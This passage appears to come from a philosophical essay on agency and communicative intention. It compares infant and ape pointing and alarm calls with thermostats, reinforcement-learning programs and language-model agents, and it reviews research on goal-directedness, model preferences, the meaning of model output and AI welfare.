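Apes can nonetheless change their signals according to what a partner has seen. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three bonobos, including Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with symbols. Someone hid a treat under one of several cups while the bonobo watched. Townrow either watched or had his view blocked. He then asked where the treat was and waited ten seconds. If Townrow found the treat, the bonobo could have it. When Townrow had not seen where the treat was hidden, the bonobos pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner and on about 20% more trials.

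When the bonobos could point, Townrow was asking the same question in both conditions, so they had to use something that had happened earlier, as did the infants who knew which object an adult had missed. They may have represented him as ignorant, or they may have learned that he needs help after a barrier has blocked his view and that otherwise they can wait. A bonobo that represented ignorance should be able to use that representation for other purposes. For example, it might expect an ignorant person to search, and be surprised if he picked the right cup out of fifty the first time.

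The study also had only three subjects. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect and called the study a valuable contribution. But Tauzin, in the reply *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, cites considerably larger samples and tests in which earlier experience could not have helped, and suggests that adjusting communication to what others know may be specific to humans. Two or three successful bonobos are enough to show that some apes can make this adjustment, at least after long experience with people, but not that apes do it spontaneously with one another.

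Wild chimpanzees provide some evidence of communicative intention. *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* describes experiments in which chimpanzees that came across a model snake were more likely to call if newly arriving companions did not know about it. Sooty mangabeys, which are monkeys, made no such adjustment, but most of those tested were juveniles and may have lacked experience. Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013) presented chimpanzees with a model python in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*. Two of the chimpanzees' three kinds of alarm call showed the usual signs of intentional gesture. The chimpanzees called when friends arrived, watched them, looked back and forth between them and the python, and stopped only once the others were safe.

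These chimpanzees' calls, though naturally described as warnings to their friends, could have other explanations. A companion who doesn't know about a snake may behave differently from one who does, for instance by strolling towards it, and this could prompt the call. A caller might also be upset when a friend is near a snake and calm down when the friend has moved away. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, point out that studies with natural dangers cannot control for what the animals have already learned, so they used an unusually large spider instead.

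### Doing without Grice

*Exorcising Grice's ghost* (Townsend, Koski, Moore and colleagues, 2017) rejects the assumption that producing a signal voluntarily requires attributing mental states to anyone, because researchers could say very little about most animals if every test of intentional communication had to establish thoughts about thoughts. The paper breaks intentional communication down into requirements that researchers can test separately, and in the same way for calls and gestures. Roughly, the signaller must have a goal, produce the signal voluntarily and direct it at a recipient as a means to that goal. The signal must also change the recipient's behaviour in a way that helps to bring the goal about.

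This lets researchers compare a chimpanzee's alarm call with an infant's point without first deciding whether either creature thinks about minds. It also makes clear that checking the audience is evidence about whether the signaller directs the call at somebody, and that stopping when the friend is safe is evidence about the signaller's goal.

Olivier Morin objects, in Cognition and Culture's *Exit Ghost?*, that such requirements leave out something important about communication. An angler deliberately uses a lure to change what a fish does. But fish would do better to ignore lures, whereas human brains have arguably evolved to be receptive to human words. Grice's view offers an explanation of what that receptiveness consists in. The objection raises a version of the problem with salting someone's food to make him drink. One could answer it by requiring that the signal work only because the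 recipient treats it as a signal, which the fish does not. Alarm calls and pointing would then not need Grice's full set of intentions. But one would still have to explain what treating something as a signal involves, and Griceans would say that this explanation again requires intentions.

### What a request is for

The best evidence that a request is more than a routine comes from creatures asking for something they can't see. Liszkowski reports an experiment in which infants, but not chimpanzees, pointed to the empty place where a desirable object usually was. In a similar experiment, a puppet disappeared behind a screen, and Southgate and colleagues suspect that the infants were pointing to a hidden thing rather than an absent one. In 2015 Manuel Bohn, Josep Call and Tomasello used places where the supply had actually run out. Both apes and twelve-month-olds pointed to the empty place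 to ask for more of what had been there, but only if what they could still see was worse.

This looks like the flexibility a rat shows when it stops working for food it has come to dislike. A detached representation of the absent thing and its value would explain why the requests depended on the alternative. A routine could explain this only if the infants and apes had learned separately what to do for each combination of things. It is therefore reasonable to think that one-year-olds and apes sometimes represent what they are asking for, although the experiment did not require them to think about what the adult believed.

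The evidence that infants represent other minds is weaker at twelve months. Infants of this age and some bonobos keep track of what a partner has seen. They might be representing the partner's ignorance, or only what the partner saw earlier. Some children correct an adult who misunderstands their request but happens to give them the right thing. These children probably represent what the adult thinks they want, but they are at least eighteen months old. No experiment has yet shown whether this ability develops between twelve and eighteen months, or whether infants have it from the start and younger ones don't mind being misunderstood. Researchers could give twelve-month-olds a reason to mind. An adult would misunderstand an infant's point but hand over the right toy, and would later choose the next toy, out of the infant's sight, based on what she thought the infant wanted. If infants pointed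 again while already holding the toy, but only when the adult's mistake would affect the next choice, their pointing would be hard to explain by the toy they held or by their usual experience of pointing.

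## Applying the criteria to artificial systems

Unlike an infant, a language model can explain at length what it is trying to do, but it is doubtful whether it is trying to do anything. The criteria for agency give different verdicts on three artificial systems:

- A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold.
- A maze program has learned to reach the cheese in a computer maze. Its engineers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. They have since frozen the program, so it no longer learns.
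- A language-model agent has to book a hotel room in Lisbon for under €100 a night. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training makes it follow instructions. As an agent, it can also search websites and press buttons on them, and it reads the results before taking the next step.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Maze program | Language-model agent |
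|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Corrects the temperature, always in the same way | Corrects its course, but has only one task | Can change its means, and can stop |
| Use of information | Only through the engineer's knowledge | Yes, through training | Yes, through training |
| Represented goal | The setting of the dial, at most | Uncertain | The written request, and perhaps an inner state |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No |

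Control comes in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that a thermostat can vary only what the heater does. The language-model agent can try another website if one is down, and it can use the same websites for a new end if the user wants a flat instead. Its means and ends therefore vary independently, as Hurley required. It starts only when someone gives it a task, but human agents such as waiters also act on request.

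On Dretske's account, the thermostat does not itself use information, because an engineer connected its metal strip to the heating. The maze program has a stronger claim to use information. Training strengthened some of its connections because what they responded to indicated the way to the cheese, much as training gave the tone its effect on the rat. But engineers can copy a trained program, and the copy, like one of Dretske's magnetic bacteria, has never learned anything. Yet it would be odd if the original used information and an exact copy did not.

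It is hard to tell what goal a trained program represents, if any. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained programs on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the programs usually ran past it to the end. The programs had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had learned something else, and nobody could have seen this while the coin stayed in its usual place.

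The user gives the language-model agent its goal in writing. If the user changes "Lisbon" to "Porto", the agent's searches and booking change too, so something guides the agent by representing the city. This might be only the words of the request, which would guide the agent as a shopping list guides a shopper.

### If the booking fails

Barandiaran and colleagues wrote before language-model agents existed, but their conditions for minimal agency exclude all three systems. The agent that books hotels comes closest to meeting the asymmetry condition, since it adjusts its own interactions with the world. But it isn't clear whether the individual is the stored model, which serves thousands of users at once, or the single run that starts with the request and ends with the booking. The condition about norms is also a problem, because the agent isn't affected if the booking fails.

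Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, start from the same conditions but conclude that systems built on large models show more agency than any earlier kind of AI. They take individuality to mean only that a system is distinct from its environment, and they consider the condition about norms met if goals guide the system's behaviour, whoever set those goals. A thermostat might meet both conditions on this reading, but Wissuchek and Zschech also require a system to adapt. They disagree with Barandiaran and colleagues about whether an agent's goals have to be its own, but hardly at all about language models.

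One can test the requirement of self-maintenance by imagining a language-model agent that earns money by booking hotels and uses it to rent the computers it runs on. If it earns too little, it stops running. Its work helps to sustain it, though it doesn't make its own parts as a bacterium does. It would be strange to say that a second agent, which books hotels in exactly the same way but whose owner pays for its computers, isn't acting at all. Self-maintenance may explain why success matters to a creature, but it seems a poor test of whether the creature acts.

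Defenders of the biological view can reply that a living creature's needs determine what is relevant to it. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) wrote in *The Problem of Meaning* that engineers had found it difficult to build systems that are sensitive to what matters in a context. Language models have since become much better at picking out what matters for a task. The remaining difference from living creatures is that the task matters to the user rather than to the model.

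Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, would rather describe a system's profile across seven capacities than decide whether it is an agent. The capacities, which all come in degrees, are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the plan of a room both rank low on these capacities, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents. They note that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which limits the agents' autonomy without removing their agency.

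Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes stricter minimum requirements for calling software an agent. The software must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals in several steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first requirement. The same language model can therefore be part of an agent when someone connects it to a booking website, but not when it only answers questions. Bent deliberately avoids the word "agency" and makes no claim about the philosophical notion.

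### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

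0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenters can now change where the cheese usually is, or make the ice so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four:

| Situation | Chance if it tries left | Chance if it tries right |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Worse ice | 0.70 | 0.30 |
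| Cheese usually on the left and worse ice | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that had learned of these changes and was trying to get the cheese would switch to the left after either change alone, but not after both together. A mouse that switched whenever anything was new would wrongly switch after both.

The method can also show what the mouse is trying to get. Suppose the experimenters give it cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenters can also stop its choice from affecting its position. If it still changes its choice when the cheese moves, it isn't doing so to get the cheese. This is the same idea as Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, with the advantage that one can apply it without first knowing which part of a system makes the decisions or what those decisions are for.

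A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, it would keep turning that device on as the room got colder. The frozen maze program would likewise keep making its old moves if the controls changed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designer would have built a different thermostat if heaters cooled rooms, and that training in a different maze would have produced a different program. They therefore count a thermostat as an agent if the process that created it is included, and the same applies to the maze program.

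The language-model agent can probably pass the test without its creators retraining it. If a notice on the website says that the "confirm" and "cancel" buttons have changed places, the agent can press "cancel" to make the booking. People also usually pass the test by adapting when they are told about a change.

Most of Hershberger's chicks failed a test much like this one, and Dretske's magnetic bacteria would fail it too. On this definition, the bacterium's swimming is the work of an agent only if we include natural selection. The bacterium therefore meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but fails this test, while the language-model agent passes the test but doesn't meet the conditions. The results differ because the conditions require behaviour to serve the system itself, while the test requires it to depend on its consequences.

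### Rules that change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look instead at how a system transforms its input. They distinguish three classes. In each case, I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise:

- In Class I, R = αI + ε. The system only scales its input by a factor α, so anyone who knew α could work back from the response to the input, apart from the noise.
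- In Class II, R = T[I] + ε. The transformation T can change the input more thoroughly and can draw on a memory of earlier inputs, but T itself never changes.
- In Class III, Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). After each response, a rule G changes the transformation that the next input will meet.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but they do not claim that all Class III systems are agents. This qualification is necessary because one of their Class III examples is an electrical component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity.

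"Intentional Behaviour without Representations" puts the ordinary thermostat in Class I. This seems wrong by the paper's own definition, since the heating comes on at both 12 and 19 degrees, and nobody could infer the temperature from the heating being on. The paper also lists a simple on/off thermostat under Class II. The thermostat does not reach Class III under either classification.

Class III is difficult to distinguish from Class II. If we treat the current transformation Tₜ as part of the system's memory, a single fixed rule maps Tₜ and the input to the response and Tₜ₊₁. A language model's connections stay fixed while it generates text, but each word it writes becomes part of its input and affects what it writes next. We could describe this as a fixed rule with a growing memory or as a rule that changes. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier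 states back into themselves, in Class III, although a trained network's connections can also be fixed. They also reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's point of view, which is hard to reconcile with a classification that seems to depend on how an observer describes the system.

### Imagining outcomes and keeping to a purpose

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, holds that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. For example, an agent can represent what would happen if it went left, even if it goes right. Davoody Beni intends this definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

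Davoody Beni's definition sounds similar to Kenton and colleagues', but it requires the agent to have a model of its actions' consequences. Kenton and colleagues' mouse must behave differently when its actions have different consequences, which it could learn to do by trial and error. The robot with a separate table entry for each bet about the sticking door would eventually meet their definition if it kept learning, but it wouldn't meet Davoody Beni's because it doesn't model how the door works.

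A thermostat has no such model, and as far as we know neither does a bacterium. Some reinforcement-learning programs do, such as a chess program that examines possible replies before it moves, while others only learn which moves tend to work in which positions. A language-model agent may write that a hotel by the airport would be cheap but mean a long taxi ride, which at least describes an outcome it could then avoid. The world-model theorem does not settle whether such an agent uses a model to compare its options.

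Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that agency takes more than representing goals and working out how to achieve them. In his summary, *Representation and Agency* (April 2026), he distinguishes two ways of talking about an AI system's goals. A system is "outcome-directed" if its behaviour shows a pattern of bringing something about. It is "goal-directed" if it uses real inner representations of certain kinds to produce that behaviour.

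Instrumentalism guarantees some coherence among a system's goals, because a system that kept undoing its own work would show no pattern from which to ascribe goals to it. Realism does not guarantee this, because a realist might find two inner states that represent different goals, each producing sensible behaviour while active, with nothing to stop them from working against each other.

An agent that has to keep a company's travel costs down and its travellers happy might book an expensive hotel at ten o'clock, cancel it at eleven because of the price, and book the same room again at noon. Each step is a reasonable way to achieve one of its goals, but the company pays a cancellation fee for nothing. Shea argues that an agent needs mechanisms for weighing its goals in a fairly stable way, as a person does when she wants to eat everything at a buffet but also wants her friends to respect her.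 He adds that the more sophisticated a system is at pursuing goals, the greater the danger that it will work against itself.

This is a useful addition, but not a simple test. A thermostat never undermines its own efforts, but only because it has a single goal, and people often undermine theirs. Shea accepts that substantial incoherence is normal in human beings and treats the sophistication of these mechanisms as one dimension of agency among others. With language models, we also have to know whether the model or each run of it is supposed to be coherent. The same model may argue for a policy with one user and against it with another. If each run is a separate agent, this is no stranger than two people disagreeing, but if the model is the agent, it has very little unity of purpose.

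### Blocks and keys

A system can fail at a task because it is unable to do it or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. In one task, models were given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. To estimate R*, the researchers asked the same models to find the height of a single block, then calculated how tall their towers would be if they always measured that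 carefully. As an invented example, if random towers averaged 15 centimetres, a model's towers averaged 17, and full use of its ability would give 18, its score would be 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Urging one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level of its estimated ability. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, so the test seems to measure something fairly general.

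These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores are also hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions, and that its developers may also have trained it to finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be balancing two goals, like the people in the snack experiments who kept pressing for reasons the experimenters hadn't thought of.

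Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The useless key seems to have attracted the model in roughly the way a signal for food attracts a pigeon.

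They then trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, which it did with about 70% accuracy. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction is what the model "believed", many of its mistakes came from a false map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, which its behaviour alone could not have shown.

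This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which is odd if the model was acting on the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because the reconstruction is blurry. The fit did improve when they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right. They also changed the model's internal activity, but this altered its choices only when they changed every layer of the network at once, not when they changed a single layer at the places from which they had decoded the map. So they have found information about the grid in the model, but have not shown that the model uses it in the form they decoded.

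### Preferences that do no work

Language models also make choices without being told which option to pick. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the chosen one. Models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models were also less likely to have circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). This is some evidence of the coherence Shea asks for, although a consistent ranking of tasks falls well short of a mechanism for weighing goals.

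The models' strongest preference was for what Wang and colleagues call "leisure", meaning questions whose natural answers resembled what models write when they are free to write anything. A model may favour such a question simply because the answer is the sort of text it is most likely to produce anyway. It would still have a stable disposition to choose these questions, which is all Wang and colleagues mean by a preference, but it would not need to represent the answer as worth having.

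One way to test whether a preference is more than a pattern of choices is to see whether it makes a model work harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The rankings inferred from these choices predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Other language models judged the results without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

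When a sponsor promised an outcome that the model ranked highly, the model's work beat its work for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Telling the models how important it was to perform well improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they were able to do better. Harmful outcomes tended to make their work worse, so they did not ignore the promise altogether.

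This resembles a devaluation test that the models failed. Their writing did not depend on how highly they ranked the outcome, although their rankings were consistent. As with rats, failing shows less than passing would, because a model might treat the sponsor as obviously fictional or try equally hard for any decent cause. But Zhou and Ackerman are right that a consistent ranking of outcomes is not by itself evidence that the outcomes motivate the model to do anything else.

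### Talking about goals

Language models learn from text in which people often explain their actions by their goals. A model would therefore write fluently about its goals whether or not it had any, so its fluency is not evidence either way. A match between what it writes about its goals and what it does might be evidence that it has them.

So far, models' statements match their behaviour unevenly. In one of Everitt and colleagues' runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a more systematic test. The researchers inferred from models' decisions how much weight they gave to avoiding different mistakes, and compared this with the models' own descriptions. All the models tested struggled to describe the priorities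 that explained their decisions.

Models are better at reporting how likely they think something is than at reporting their priorities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs that seem to underlie their answers, especially for the most capable models. So it would be a mistake to dismiss everything a model writes about itself. The difference may arise because a model has access to its estimates but not to its priorities, or because its training rewarded accuracy only about its estimates.

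People are unreliable about their motives too, as Davidson's poisoner shows, but we can check what they say against what they do. We can do the same with the agent in Lisbon. If it writes that it chose a hotel because the hotel is near the station, we can run the task again with the hotel further from the station and everything else unchanged. If it still chooses that hotel, being near the station was not its reason.

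### Does a language model mean what it writes?

Whether a language model has communicative intentions in Grice's sense is easy to confuse with whether its sentences mean anything.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if a language model has no intentions, its output has no meaning at all. A public language depends on conventions, but something has to settle which convention applies on a given occasion. "Gift", for instance, means a present in English and poison in German, and it is natural to think that the speaker's intentions settle which of these she has said. The paper argues that every expression, not just an ambiguous one, needs intentions to settle which convention applies.

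That conclusion is hard to accept. When a railway station's computer puts together an announcement that the Leeds train is late, passengers learn that it is late, even if nobody intended to tell them so on this occasion. One could appeal to the engineers' intention that the computer produce English, but the makers of language models have that intention too. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) suggests that communicative intentions may be one source of meaning and that the output of language models has another. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also defends the view that language models' output is meaningful. If either is right, the fact that a model's sentences make sense doesn't show that the model intends anything.

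*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the best argument against communicative intentions in language models. It says that such intentions are fairly stable and fit with an agent's other intentions and beliefs, whereas language models arguably have no lasting aims for their sentences to serve. A woman who tells you that a bridge is closed usually wants you to avoid it and will be annoyed if you drive there anyway, but a chatbot that writes the same sentence may write the opposite a minute later if the user insists.

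The best opposing argument starts from what we accept in infants. We accept that a one-year-old intends to get a toy, even if the intention ends once she has it. A language-model agent that emails a hotel to ask for a quiet room also has a task that its message serves. If the hotel checks the wrong dates and replies that it has no rooms free, the agent will often write back to correct the misunderstanding. On Moore's account, to communicate intentionally, the agent might need to represent only that the hotel should attend to its message and what the hotel should do.

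There is evidence that models represent something about their users. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, could tell from the internal activity of six models whether a user who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation of it. By default, three of the six failed to act on this, for example by criticising a project that the user only wanted someone to notice. But this finding concerns a model's grasp of someone else's intention, and a model might represent what users mean perfectly well without intending them to recognise anything.

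The test in which the right toy is given for the wrong reason would be more relevant. Suppose the hotel misreads the request and thinks the guest is hard of hearing, but gives her the quiet room anyway. An agent that wanted only the room would have no reason to write again. If it did write to clear up the mistake, that would be some evidence that it wanted the hotel to understand, although models are trained on many polite corrections and may simply produce another. To rule that out, one could check whether the agent corrects the hotel's mistakes about its own request more often than similar mistakes about something else.

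### Agency and welfare

Many people think that only a being that can feel can have its life go well or badly. If so, an artificial system that feels nothing has no moral claim on us, however clever it is. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats consciousness and "robust agency" as separate possible grounds for moral status. Robust agency, as Shea describes it, involves having real inner representations of certain kinds and calculating with them in various ways. A language-model agent might therefore matter morally because of how it pursues its goals, even if it is not conscious.

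The choice of criterion has practical consequences. If adjusting behaviour to reach an outcome were enough, thermostats would have interests, which is absurd. If self-maintenance were what counted, bacteria would have interests and language models would not. The requirements that Shea and Davoody Beni set come closer to what seems to matter when we worry about frustrating somebody's aims. Wang and colleagues note that models' preferences may support claims about their welfare, but they measured only dispositions to choose, to avoid the question of consciousness. Kagan and colleagues warn that describing two systems in the same terms does not give them the same moral status.

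The main objection is that an agent without feelings has nothing at stake. Suppose the agent in Lisbon represents its goal, compares the outcomes of its options, weighs the price against the noise, and still fails to find a room. If the agent has no conscious experience, its failure is bad for the traveller, but it is hard to see how it could be bad *for the agent*. More sophisticated planning doesn't seem to help, because the agent still couldn't be disappointed.

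Defenders of robust agency can reply that welfare may consist in getting what one wants, not in how getting it feels. A mother who wants her estranged son to be happy arguably has a better life if he is, even if she never finds out. But she is a conscious person who cares about him, so even if the example shows that a particular benefit need not be felt, it does not show that a being with no feelings can benefit from anything.

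The objection also conflates feeling with consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined beings he calls "Vulcans", who are conscious and have aims but never feel pleasure or distress, and he thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill one for a trivial reason. If he is right, feeling is not necessary for moral status. But his Vulcans are conscious, so the example doesn't show that an agent without consciousness can have moral status. Someone convinced by the objection can restate it in terms of consciousness. The case for robust agency as a separate ground for moral status then depends on whether wanting something can matter when no one experiences the wanting.
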